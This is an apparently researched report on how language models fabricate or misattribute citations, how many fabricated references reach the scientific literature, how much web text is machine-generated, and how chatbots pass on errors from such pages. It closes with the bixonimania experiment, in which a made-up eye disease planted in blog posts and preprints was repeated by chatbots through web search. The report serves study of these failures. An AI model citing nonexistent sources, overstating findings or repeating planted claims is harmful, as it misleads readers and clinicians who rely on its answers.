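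Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) separate the two faults in *HALLUHARD*. They wrote 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, had a second model ask follow-up questions, and told the tested models to cite sources. For every topic except programming, an automated judge then fetched the full text of the sources and checked whether each one existed and whether it supported the claim. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but stated that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

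In a test by Fan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60 percent of cases without web search and in about 30 percent with it, the best result of any model tested. Even models that could search still made claims their sources didn't support, and errors became more common later in a conversation as models built on their earlier mistakes. Fan and colleagues chose hard questions about little-known material, so these are not rates for everyday use. By comparison, GPT-5 with search reaches about 95 percent accuracy on SimpleQA. In a check of ten responses, the judge used in the test agreed with human annotators only 88 percent of the time on whether a source supported a claim.

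A test of newer models found hardly any invented sources. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a study in which Shin and colleagues had three models write 270 cardiology reviews with web search switched on, then checked all 8,050 references against the medical index PubMed. They found problems in 11.5 percent of references from GPT-5.5, 29.2 percent from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6 percent from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Of these errors, 0.6 percent were pure fabrications, while 77 percent were references with a valid PubMed number that belonged to a different article.

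The figure does not measure how often real papers are cited for claims they don't contain, though Yesil Science describes it that way. A citation can have a wrong number and still give the correct title of a paper that fully supports the sentence. The study is good evidence that fabrication has become rare in this setting, but weaker evidence of how often the sources support the text.

Estimates of how many citations are unsupported depend heavily on who or what checks them. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and Han (2026) ran checkers of different strictness on the same answers from research agents, which are systems that search the literature and write cited reports. The checkers judged between about 3 and about 18 percent of the citations unsupported. They mostly agreed on which citations were sound, but often flagged different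 ones as bad. Figures from different studies therefore can't safely be compared with each other, or with the 17 percent for human authors in medicine.

Small models seem to do worse. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), an agent small enough to run on a personal device left about 42 percent of its cited claims unsupported even in its best configuration. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that working links and relevant sources can hide factual failures by commercial research agents. A reader who clicks on a link and finds a real article on the right subject may well stop checking.

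### Missing qualifications

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They measured how often the summaries drew broader conclusions than the originals, for example by omitting that a drug had worked only in mice. Most of the models overgeneralised, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. However, the newest models tested date from early 2025, so the rates and the trend may not hold for later models.

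People leave out qualifications too, as most of those who cited Porter and Jick's letter on opioids did, but that omission spread over years and through hundreds of papers. A model can drop a study's qualification the first time someone asks for a summary, and again each time another reader asks.

Neither of Kalai and colleagues' causes directly explains this. The model is given the source text, so it does not have to recall a rare fact, and abstaining does not help when the finding itself is real. Qualifications are easy to cut when a summary has to be short, but that would not explain why newer models did worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering the models' "temperature", a setting that controls how often they pick less likely tokens, and testing whether their summaries extend a study's conclusions beyond their original limits.

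## How many fabricated references are in the scientific literature?

Counts of fabricated references in scientific papers vary widely. One audit estimates that authors added about 147,000 to four large collections of papers in 2025 alone, based on how much more often references fail to match any known work than they did before ChatGPT. This method covers whole collections but doesn't identify which references are fake. Another audit searched just over three years of biomedical articles for demonstrably false references and found 4,046. This approach produces a list of cases but misses many.

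### The rise in unmatched references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers. They considered only titles and worked in three steps:

1. They searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of academic work. This matched 95.1 percent of the references.
2. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove entries that were not academic works, and then extracted the remaining titles again in case software had misread them. That left 1.54 percent unmatched.
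3. They looked for the rest in Google Scholar. A reference passed if the search returned a matching record, or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

A reference that fails all three steps is not necessarily fabricated. It may belong to a journal that no database covers, or the software may still have garbled its title. But the unmatched share was fairly stable from 2020 until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues treat that earlier level as the normal rate of such problems and everything above it as hallucination. Their regression is more elaborate, but the idea is:

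fabricated references ≈ (unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023) × number of references

They applied this to three collections of preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and to a sample from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles.

| Collection | Subjects | References checked | Excess share, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Mathematics, physics, computing | 44.1 million | 0.39% |
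| bioRxiv | Biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 26.8 million | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | Medicine and biology | 19.2 million | 0.27% |

By this measure, about one in 52 references in SSRN was fabricated. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

That total may leave out most of PubMed Central. The paper puts the excess for August 2025 at 3,353 references in arXiv, 478 in bioRxiv, 767 in SSRN and 8,140 in PubMed Central, but the last two numbers are probably swapped. If the SSRN papers cover the same years as the others, they contain roughly 400,000 references a month, and 1.91 percent of that is about 7,600. The PubMed Central sample contains about 280,000 a month, and 0.27 percent of that is about 760. If the numbers are swapped, the total includes only the sampled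 tenth of PubMed Central, and the other nine tenths would add about 80,000.

The fabricated references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10 percent of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were rose by only 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a "few bad apples" can't be responsible. Their conclusion fits arXiv, bioRxiv and PubMed Central well, but it fits SSRN less well, because the share of papers there with mostly unmatched references rose by 2 points.

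The method probably undercounts in some ways. It ignores false authors, journals and page numbers if the title is real. It also accepts a made-up title once several papers have cited it, so it can miss the fabricated references that spread furthest. But it could also overcount, because it assumes that ordinary mismatches have stayed at their old level. For PubMed Central, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in that level would account for more than a third of the measured excess.

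### Audits that look for individual fakes

Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, once used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. Topaz knew that chatbots invent references and checked every one, but the journal's editor still queried a reference that turned out to be false. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that this error led to a search for similar cases in 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers. Topaz and colleagues published the results as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026.

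The papers contained 125.6 million references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes that the team verified only the 97.1 million that had a DOI or a PubMed number. They used a language model to separate likely fabrications from harmless differences such as shortened titles, and independent human reviewers validated the results. According to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*, the audit flagged 4,046 references as fabricated, in 2,810 papers published between January 2023 and February 2026.

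The share of PubMed-indexed papers with fabricated references rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The number of fabricated references rose faster, from about 4 per 10,000 papers to 56.9, because affected papers in 2026 had more of them on average. In the worst case Topaz described to 林, 18 of the 30 references checked in a 2025 cancer paper were fabricated. The fabricated references fitted the paper's narrow surgical subject and named real experts as authors.

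The rate was also about 57 percent higher in review articles than in other papers. Topaz worries about this because clinical guidelines draw on reviews. But reviews tend to have long reference lists, so their authors may be no more careless with each reference.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked much more by hand in *GhostCite*. They collected 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025, and searched for the papers' 2.2 million references in databases and on the web. Their software flagged 2,530 references whose titles differed too much from the closest match. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month looking for these, checking each at least twice.

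More than half of the flagged references, 1,301, were genuine, and another 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid. Of these, 136 were real works with seriously wrong details, and 603 were references nobody could trace, which Xu and colleagues call ghosts. At least one invalid reference appeared in 604 papers (1.07 percent). The yearly share of such papers stayed between 0.76 and 0.98 percent through 2024, then rose to 1.61 percent in 2025. That is only about 105 more papers than the earlier rate would have produced.

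Some ghosts have nothing to do with language models. A 2022 security paper, published before ChatGPT's release, cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as part of a 2021 conference whose proceedings contain no such paper. Others look generated, such as a 2025 reference to "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson in the "Journal of Software Engineering". Xu and colleagues also count internal or restricted works they couldn't trace as ghosts, so at most 603 of the references they flagged were fabricated.

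Other audits of computer science found sharper increases. Naddaf and Quill describe a study by Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe of nearly 18,000 papers from three conferences, in which the share with a potentially hallucinated reference rose from about 0.3 percent in 2024 to 2.6 percent in 2025. The librarian Aaron Tay adds that there were nearly 300 such papers, half of them from EMNLP 2025, the latest conference in the study. An analysis of four other conferences from 2025 found such references in 2 to 6 percent of papers, but its count included references to real works with reworded titles.

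*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, uses an unusually strict definition of a hallucinated reference. The researchers selected 904 references that appeared to cite publications in their field but that software had not linked to a known paper. For 239 of these, a search by title also found nothing. The researchers called a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches failed too and it contained details they could show to be false. They did not count incomplete references to real papers.

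### A sample from five publishers

The best-known estimate for science as a whole comes from *Nature*'s news team and the reference-checking company Grounded AI. Naddaf and Quill report that Grounded AI sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025, with equal numbers for each month from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. The sample included journal articles, book chapters and conference papers from every subject.

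Grounded AI's software looked up each reference and gave each publication a risk score, based on how many serious errors it had and how typical they were of AI. To learn which errors were typical, the company had two models generate 20,000 artificial papers and examined the mistakes. Journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. Of these, 65 contained at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. The suspicious references in another 22 were genuine, and 13 cases remained unclear, for example because the reference named a regional journal in a language other than English.

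If the same proportion holds for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, the total is:

65 / 4,000 × 7,000,000 ≈ 114,000

*Nature* rounds this to "more than 110,000". With only 65 cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 85,000 to 140,000 by chance alone. The sample also gives five large publishers equal weight and leaves out small ones, which have fewer resources for checking references. The journalists read only the top 100, although the software found some risk in a few hundred more. These last two limits suggest that the real number is higher.

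However, the team did not run the same check on publications from before ChatGPT, so some of the 65 may contain the older kind of untraceable reference that Xu and colleagues found in conference papers from 2020 to 2022. Choosing papers by how AI-like their errors were should reduce this problem but can't remove it.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

The 147,000 are references, while *Nature*'s 110,000 are publications with at least one bad reference, so the similarity of the two numbers is a coincidence. The next table puts the main results for 2025 on common scales. The rate per 100,000 references for Topaz and colleagues is a rough calculation from their share of affected papers, using the audit's averages of 1.44 fabricated references per affected paper and 39 checked references per paper.

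| Audit | Papers | What it counts | Per 100,000 references | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central, August 2025 | Excess of unmatched references | 270 | Not given |
| Topaz and colleagues | Open-access biomedical papers | References flagged as fabricated | About 8 | 0.22% |
| Xu and colleagues | AI and security conferences | Untraceable or seriously wrong, checked by hand | Not given | 1.61% |
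| *Nature* and Grounded AI | Five large publishers | Nonexistent works, checked by hand | Not given | 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three computer science conferences | Potentially hallucinated references | Not given | 2.6% |

The top two rows are the hardest to reconcile because both concern PubMed Central, yet Zhao and colleagues' rate is more than thirty times that of Topaz and colleagues. Applied to the whole archive, the higher rate implies about 7,600 fabricated references in one month, nearly twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in 38 months.

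Much of the difference probably comes from the 28.5 million references, 23 percent of the total, that the *Lancet* audit did not check because they had no PubMed identifier. *Practical Neurology* lists this exclusion among the audit's limitations. One would expect most fabrications to be among these references, because journals and databases usually add an identifier by matching a reference to an existing record, and a made-up article has none. If 1.2 percent of the unchecked references were fabricated, that alone would produce Zhao and colleagues' overall rate of 0.27 percent.

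The *Lancet* audit may also have missed fabrications among the references it did check. According to Practical Neurology, its validation estimated precision (the share of flagged references that are fabricated) but not recall (the share of fabricated references that get flagged), so the number it missed is unknown. Topaz gives the system's accuracy as 91 percent, which presumably means precision. In that case, around 360 of the 4,046 flagged references are false alarms. Topaz's main technical worry was false alarms, since even a tiny error rate produces thousands of them among 97 million references. A system built to avoid false alarms will usually miss more fabrications.

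Zhao and colleagues may err in the other direction, by counting real works as fabricated. In Xu and colleagues' audit, fewer than a third of the flagged references proved invalid, so a failed match is weak evidence that any single reference is fabricated. Subtracting the old level of failed matches corrects for this only if genuine but hard-to-find works did not become more common in reference lists after 2022. They might have become more common if authors cited more preprints that were too recent to be in the databases, or if models reworded the titles of real papers, which is an error but not a fabricated work.

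The hand-checked results help to choose between the two. The share of affected papers in *Nature*'s sample is about seven times what Topaz and colleagues found for 2025, and journalists confirmed each case. Zhao and colleagues report that the share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. The low end is close to *Nature*'s 1.6 percent. The *Lancet* count is therefore best read as a minimum, and one or two papers in a hundred seems a reasonable estimate for large publishers in 2025. Estimates of the total number of fabricated references are much less certain.

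### Are language models the cause?

Language models can produce many fabricated references. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for lists of references in 40 areas of computer science. Of the 331,809 references they could extract from the answers, 50.3 percent were invalid. The rate ranged from 14.2 percent for DeepSeek's model to 94.9 percent for Tencent's Hunyuan. Recent references were far more likely to be invalid, at 98.8 percent of those dated 2025 compared with 27.6 percent of those dated 2000. Well-known papers, such as the one that introduced the image-analysis network U-Net, kept appearing across repeated runs.

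These rates can't be applied to papers, because authors don't normally ask for thirty references at once and paste them all in. Xu and colleagues also turned on web search through a third-party service, which may not have activated each company's full search tools.

In several cases, authors or journals have confirmed how false references got into a paper. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the ageing brain that *PNAS* published in September 2025 and retracted in July 2026. The commentary's authors used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references, which they didn't check. Most of the dozen or so published references could not be found in public databases, though the authors may have started with real articles and lost them in what looked like a clerical task. In May 2026 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper by an American high-school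 student who had used generative AI to find and understand sources. The journal also found signs that someone had manipulated the peer review.

For the literature as a whole, the evidence is indirect. The share of unmatched references was flat before ChatGPT and rose after it in four collections with different subjects and formats. In arXiv, subfields with more AI-styled writing in their abstracts also had more hallucinated references. The correlation is 0.44, so estimated AI use accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. The same relationship holds for individual papers. People in a hurry may both use AI more and check references less, but haste alone doesn't explain where the invented titles come from. Nick Morley, a co-founder of Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that the citation problems of 2025 are of a different kind from those his team saw before language models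 became common.

Both Zhao and colleagues and Topaz and colleagues place the sharpest increase in fabricated references in mid-2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues attribute the lag to publication delays, since biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. But that would put the jump in 2023 for people who adopted ChatGPT early, and arXiv, which posts papers without peer review, shows the same late rise. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the tools changed, as chatbots gained web search and AI research assistants began to compile references automatically. But search generally makes models invent fewer references. Perhaps many researchers used chatbots only to polish their prose at first, and began to trust them with the literature later.

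The main rival explanation is paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of papers they have often made up. The *Lancet* letter does not determine a cause, and it lists paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes. Topaz told 林 about 11 papers that one journal published within a year under the same two names, with 15 fabricated references across several unrelated fields, which looks more like the work of a business than a mistake. But paper mills can use language models too, so the two explanations overlap. The paper mill explanation would also have to account for why most affected papers contain only a few bad references among many good ones.

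Topaz also mentions changes in how databases select journals and in how journals review papers. If PubMed Central added more journals with weak checks, fabricated references would increase there even if authors' habits stayed the same. This could explain part of the biomedical trend, but not the increase on arXiv or at long-established conferences.

On this evidence, language models are probably the main cause of the increase since 2023, but they did not produce every untraceable reference, and some people used them dishonestly.

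Better models may already be reducing the number of fabricated references. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated a 2023 experiment in which 55 percent of the references in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fake. With the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated any, though some models still did. The *Lancet* data might not show a decline that has already started, because they end in February 2026 and, given publication delays, mostly reflect the tools that authors used in 2025.

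### Who cites them, and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues also compared papers containing unmatched references with others from the same field and time. They didn't know which references were fabricated, so they gave each unmatched one a probability based on its date. For example, if the unmatched share in a month was twice the old level, an unmatched reference from that month would have about an even chance of being fabricated.

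Papers with hallucinated references had last authors (in many fields the senior ones) who had published less before 2023 than those in the comparison group. The difference was 62 percent in arXiv, 63 percent in bioRxiv, 73 percent in SSRN and 27 percent in PubMed Central. Papers by one author or a small team were also more likely to contain such references. Newcomers know the literature less well, so they have less reason to suspect an unfamiliar title, and a sole author has no colleague to notice a fabricated reference.

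By 2025 these authors had caught up, and their output had grown between 1.3 and 3.1 times as much as the comparison group's. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that AI helps inexperienced or careless researchers produce more papers, and so more errors. That may be right, but many researchers who had published little by 2022 were at the start of their careers and would probably have caught up somewhat anyway.

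Many of the authors credited in fabricated references don't exist. In arXiv, authors named in hallucinated references were 22 percent less likely to match a real researcher's profile than authors in ordinary references. Those who did match were unusually prominent, with 69 percent more publications and 58 percent more citations than authors in comparable real references. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names. Next-token prediction should produce roughly this pattern, because the names that appear most often in the training corpus are the easiest to generate.

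The real references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors. If models suggested many of those too, their preference for famous names affects far more citations than the fabricated ones. This would be harder to notice because the cited works exist. But the analysis can't show which references a model suggested, and newcomers to a field may simply cite its best-known work.

### How they get past reviewers and into indexes

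arXiv has moderators who screen submissions, though not specifically for false references. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2 percent of the references in these were hallucinated, several times the rate in accepted papers, so moderators do keep out some of the worst cases. But they reject only a minority of submissions, and an estimated 78.8 percent of nonexistent references got through.

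Peer review removed few of the rest. When Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central, 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references remained. Rates of hallucinated references were markedly lower in the most influential tenth of journals and markedly higher in the least influential tenth, with no clear trend in between.

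Joe Shockman of Grounded AI told Naddaf and Quill that when publishers test the company's software on submissions, it flags about ten times as many problem references as it does in published work. This suggests that publishers catch most of them, which seems to conflict with the 85.3 percent figure. Both can be true because that figure comes only from preprints that journals eventually published, so it excludes manuscripts that editors rejected, for their references or anything else. One political science journal rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Editors appear to stop many bad manuscripts, but they seldom clean up the reference lists of the ones they accept.

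Xu and colleagues' survey gives some idea of why. Of the 94 researchers whose answers they used, 41.5 percent said they copied ready-made reference entries without checking them. Among the 75 who used AI tools, 13 admitted citing AI-suggested papers they hadn't read. Only 30 respondents answered as reviewers, but 23 of them did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Of all respondents, 91.5 percent held authors responsible for the accuracy of references.

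The sample is small, and people who answer a survey on this subject may care about it more than most. Respondents may also have exaggerated how careful they are. Still, these habits spread misprints long before language models existed, and they leave each person in the process assuming that someone else has checked the references.

At the time of the *Lancet* audit, 98.4 percent of the affected papers had neither a correction nor a retraction, and about 45 had one or the other. Many of the papers were recent, and journals can take months or years to act, but readers of the uncorrected papers had no warning.

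Other authors can copy fabricated references. Xu and colleagues found 16 conference papers that cite a real study of image recognition, AugMix, under the same wrong title. They traced the mistake to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. Google Scholar counted 220 citations of the wrong version. Software and copying caused this error without a language model, but a fabricated title can spread the same way.

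Google Scholar also creates citation-only entries from papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found that unmatched references increasingly have such an entry, with a steep rise since 2024 in all four collections. In Xu and colleagues' audit, one 2024 security paper cites a 2018 article on detecting malicious computer chips from heat maps. Google Scholar has an entry for the article and lists several papers that cite it, but nobody could find the article itself, and its volume and page numbers don't fit the journal. It may be an internal document that a group of researchers kept citing, or it may never have existed. An author who looked up the title would see a record with citations and could easily take it for a real article.

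## Do search engines and chatbots pass on errors from generated text?

Search engines list generated pages and chatbots cite them, and some of those pages contain errors. Researchers have measured how much of the web is generated text, how often chatbots cite it, and how often chatbots' answers contain errors. These measurements don't show how many of the errors came from generated pages. The evidence that some did is mostly individual cases, and the best documented concerns an eye disease that a Swedish researcher made up.

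### How much of the web is generated text?

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24 percent of web pages contained generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web scans, and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. The share was near zero before 2022 and has grown by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025.

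Such estimates depend on detectors, which are programs that look for wording typical of language models. A detector misses some generated pages and flags some that people wrote. Researchers who know both error rates can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is the share of human-written pages the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of generated pages it flags. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction with two detectors. They measured false positives on pages from before 2022, when the web contained hardly any generated text. Their main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5 percent of the English-only pages from that period, but 28.5 percent of those that mixed English with another language. In tests on text of known origin, it caught about 72 percent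 of fully generated English text and only 36 percent of generated text in other languages. Their estimate of 33 percent for English-only pages is therefore more reliable than their estimate of 17 percent for pages without English.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used the same archive and detector but got a much lower figure. Their Pew Research Center study found signs of AI authorship in 10 percent of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. They did not correct for the detector's errors, but this seems to explain only a little of the gap. Pew's notes on the method suggest a false-positive rate of around 1 percent. With a detection rate of 72 percent, the formula gives (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.72 − 0.01), or about 13 percent. Pew used a different cut-off, however, so its detection rate may have been lower.

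Short pages probably explain more. Visokay and colleagues excluded about 42 percent of the archive's pages because they had too little readable text. If none of those pages contained generated text, the 33 percent would fall to about 19 percent of all English-only pages. The generated share of the web thus depends a good deal on what counts as a page.

The share is higher among new pages. Of the pages in Pew's July sample with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35 percent showed signs of AI authorship, although only 10 to 15 percent of pages have a readable date. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the Internet Archive and also reports about 35 percent for new websites in mid-2025. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looks for whole sites that consist mostly of generated text. The highest figure comes from the search-marketing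 firm Graphite, which found that generated articles had become as numerous as human-written ones by late 2024, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

| Study | Sample | Share generated | Known detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% | Corrected in the estimate |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% | Flags about 1% of older pages |
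| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | 35%, including AI-assisted | None in their own tests on texts over 50 words |
| He and Govindan | English sites first archived January–July 2026 | 20.9% mostly generated | Flags 0.12% of human-written sites; misses most text from the newest models |
| Graphite, in Axios | New articles, 2020–2025 | About half | 4.2% false positives, 0.6% missed |

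In a 2022 report quoted by Axios, Europol, the EU's police agency, forecast that 90 percent of online content would be AI-generated by 2026. All of the figures above are far below that.

A generated page can be accurate. Dolezal and colleagues tested whether web pages contained more factual errors in months when more of them were generated, and found no significant relationship. The test was too small to settle much. Fifty people each checked claims from five pages, so it covered at most about 250 pages, or seven or eight for each of the 33 months. It also didn't compare generated pages directly with human-written ones.

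### What search results and chatbots show

Many generated pages are on sites that few people visit. In Visokay and colleagues' sample, 27.5 percent of pages on the least-linked domains contained generated text, compared with 11.6 percent on the most-linked ones, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The share was about 6 percent on American government and university domains and almost 30 percent on .com. But links are only a rough guide to readership, and none of these studies measured what people read.

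Between February and August 2025, the researchers He and Govindan put 10,000 how-to questions to Bing and classified 18,169 of the sites it returned. Of these sites, 13.6 percent consisted mostly of generated text, and at least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 44 percent of the questions. Bing ranked them only slightly lower than other sites, with a median position of 12 compared with 11. Graphite reports that a similar share of ranking articles on Google, 14 percent, were generated, but found that these tended to rank lower there.

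The 13.6 percent figure is probably too low for later searches. In September 2026 He and Govindan created 67 new sites with the current version of Wix, a commercial website builder, and their detector recognised none of them as generated.

Most owners of these sites seem to want money rather than influence. In a Common Crawl sample, He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive, such as advertisements or a service for sale, on about 80 percent of mostly generated sites and 60 percent of the others. One advertising account covered 18 sites with more than 290,000 posts in total. Each site dealt with one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one made-up author with a generated portrait. Some owners take over old web addresses. CGS.org, once the site of the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies, later hosted generic articles on subjects from weather to tattoos.

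Chatbots also cite generated text. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four chatbots with web search 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They could collect the text of 19,154 cited pages, and a commercial detector classified about 16 percent of these as generated. The rate was 27.8 percent for Copilot, 14.7 percent for Gemini, 9.4 percent for Perplexity and 7.3 percent for ChatGPT.

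The detector made no mistakes on 400 test texts. But it missed 31 percent of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing generated news, assuming all those articles were generated. If it missed the same percentage of the generated pages among those cited, the true share of cited pages that were generated would be about 23 percent.

The generated sources came from 1,754 sites, 84 percent of which supplied only one or two. Some came from PubMed Central, the biomedical archive. Another 28 came from factually.co, an AI-powered research tool according to its homepage, which also includes the admission that "Accuracy is hard". Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the generated pages were right, so their 16 percent figure measures only how often chatbots might pass on an error.

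### From a page to an answer

An error on a web page gets into a chatbot's answer in four steps:

1. A search engine's crawler copies the page, and the engine adds its text to an index.
2. When a user asks a question, the chatbot's software turns it into one or more searches. The engine ranks the matching pages by how well they fit the words and by signs of quality, such as links from other sites.
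3. The software takes passages from the top results and puts them in front of the model, together with the question.
4. The model generates an answer from this combined text, usually with links to the pages.

None of these steps necessarily checks whether the page is true. The user's main protection is competition between pages. On a common question, hundreds of reliable pages push an inaccurate one down the ranking, and if it still gets through, the other passages contradict it. If almost nothing else exists on the subject, the inaccurate page ranks first and the model has nothing to compare it with.

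The user also loses some warning signs. Someone who opens a page can see the advertisements, the odd mix of subjects and the lack of an author biography. A chatbot repeats a claim from that page in the same fluent prose it uses for one from a medical journal.

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft and the social scientist danah boyd described the problem in *Data Voids*, a 2018 report for the research institute Data & Society. A data void is a search term on which little reliable material exists, so whatever anyone publishes fills the results. One of their examples is Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town that hardly anyone searched for until a gunman attacked its church in 2017. In the hours before news organisations had published much, people with a political agenda tried to fill the results with false claims about the gunman. Other voids form around newly coined terms or terms that reliable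 writers no longer use.

In a 2019 talk to librarians, *Agnotology and Epistemological Fragmentation*, boyd connected data voids to the study of ignorance. She argued that one can spread ignorance by making doubtful or conspiratorial material easier to find than scientific material. Like many later writers on agnotology, she had deliberate campaigns in mind.

Generated text can fill a void without a campaign. A site with 20,000 posts about eggs will answer many questions that no cook or nutritionist has written about. The owner wants visitors from every possible search and probably doesn't care what the answers are. Chatbots may make voids matter more, because people tend to ask them longer and more specific questions than they type into a search box, and fewer reliable pages match a very specific question.

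### The bixonimania experiment

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, deliberately created a data void. She and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids, to see whether chatbots would treat it as real. They meant the name to warn doctors, since "mania" is a term from psychiatry, not eye medicine.

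*Nature*, which reported on the experiment in April 2026, dates the first traces of the disease to two blog posts from March 2024. Two preprints followed in April and May. One of them, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), claims to report a randomised trial "with an r-BS design". Its abstract describes exposing volunteers to "blue light" of 500 to 700 nanometres, which runs from green to red. The lead author does not exist, and his first name, Lazljiv, resembles a Serbo-Croatian word for "deceitful". According to *Nature*, the papers also thanked Starfleet Academy, named a foundation of Sideshow Bob from *The Simpsons* as a funder, and stated that the work was made up.

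Chatbots repeated the claims anyway. *Nature* reports that by mid-April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as a rare condition and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. Perplexity gave a prevalence of one person in 90,000. The chatbots more likely found the blog posts through search than learned the claims in training. The blog aicentral attributes such answers to training data that included the preprints, but that can't explain the earliest answers, which came before either preprint was online. Developers also rarely retrain a model within a month.

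The problem lasted well into the following year. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* and Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* report that chatbots might suggest bixonimania to people who described only sore, itchy eyes. A data void explains this less well, because a great deal has been written about sore eyes, even though almost nothing reliable existed on the word "bixonimania". Perhaps some models had by then been trained on text about the disease.

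The claim also appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, in November 2024. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reports on 250 Indian patients with dark circles under their eyes, or periorbital melanosis (POM). It describes bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cites one of the fake preprints. A referee would have had little reason to question this description, because it fitted the paper's finding that patients with the darkest circles spent more than six hours a day in front of screens, about twice as long as those with mild ones.

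Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers cite such papers because they let AI tools compile their references, but nobody has shown that this happened here. The authors could also have found the preprint with an ordinary search and read only its abstract, much as many people cited the 1980 letter on opioids.

*Cureus* retracted the paper in March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it and only after *Nature* had asked about it. The preprint server withdrew the paper by Izgubljenovic and colleagues on 10 April 2026, almost two years after posting it. People then also distorted the story of the hoax. According to aicentral, a popular social media thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. The 40 million figure was OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives in a day.

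Osmanovic Thunström's team planted the disease deliberately, but nobody planned what followed. The chatbots' developers did not want them to describe a fake disease, and the authors and referees at *Cureus* presumably believed it was real.

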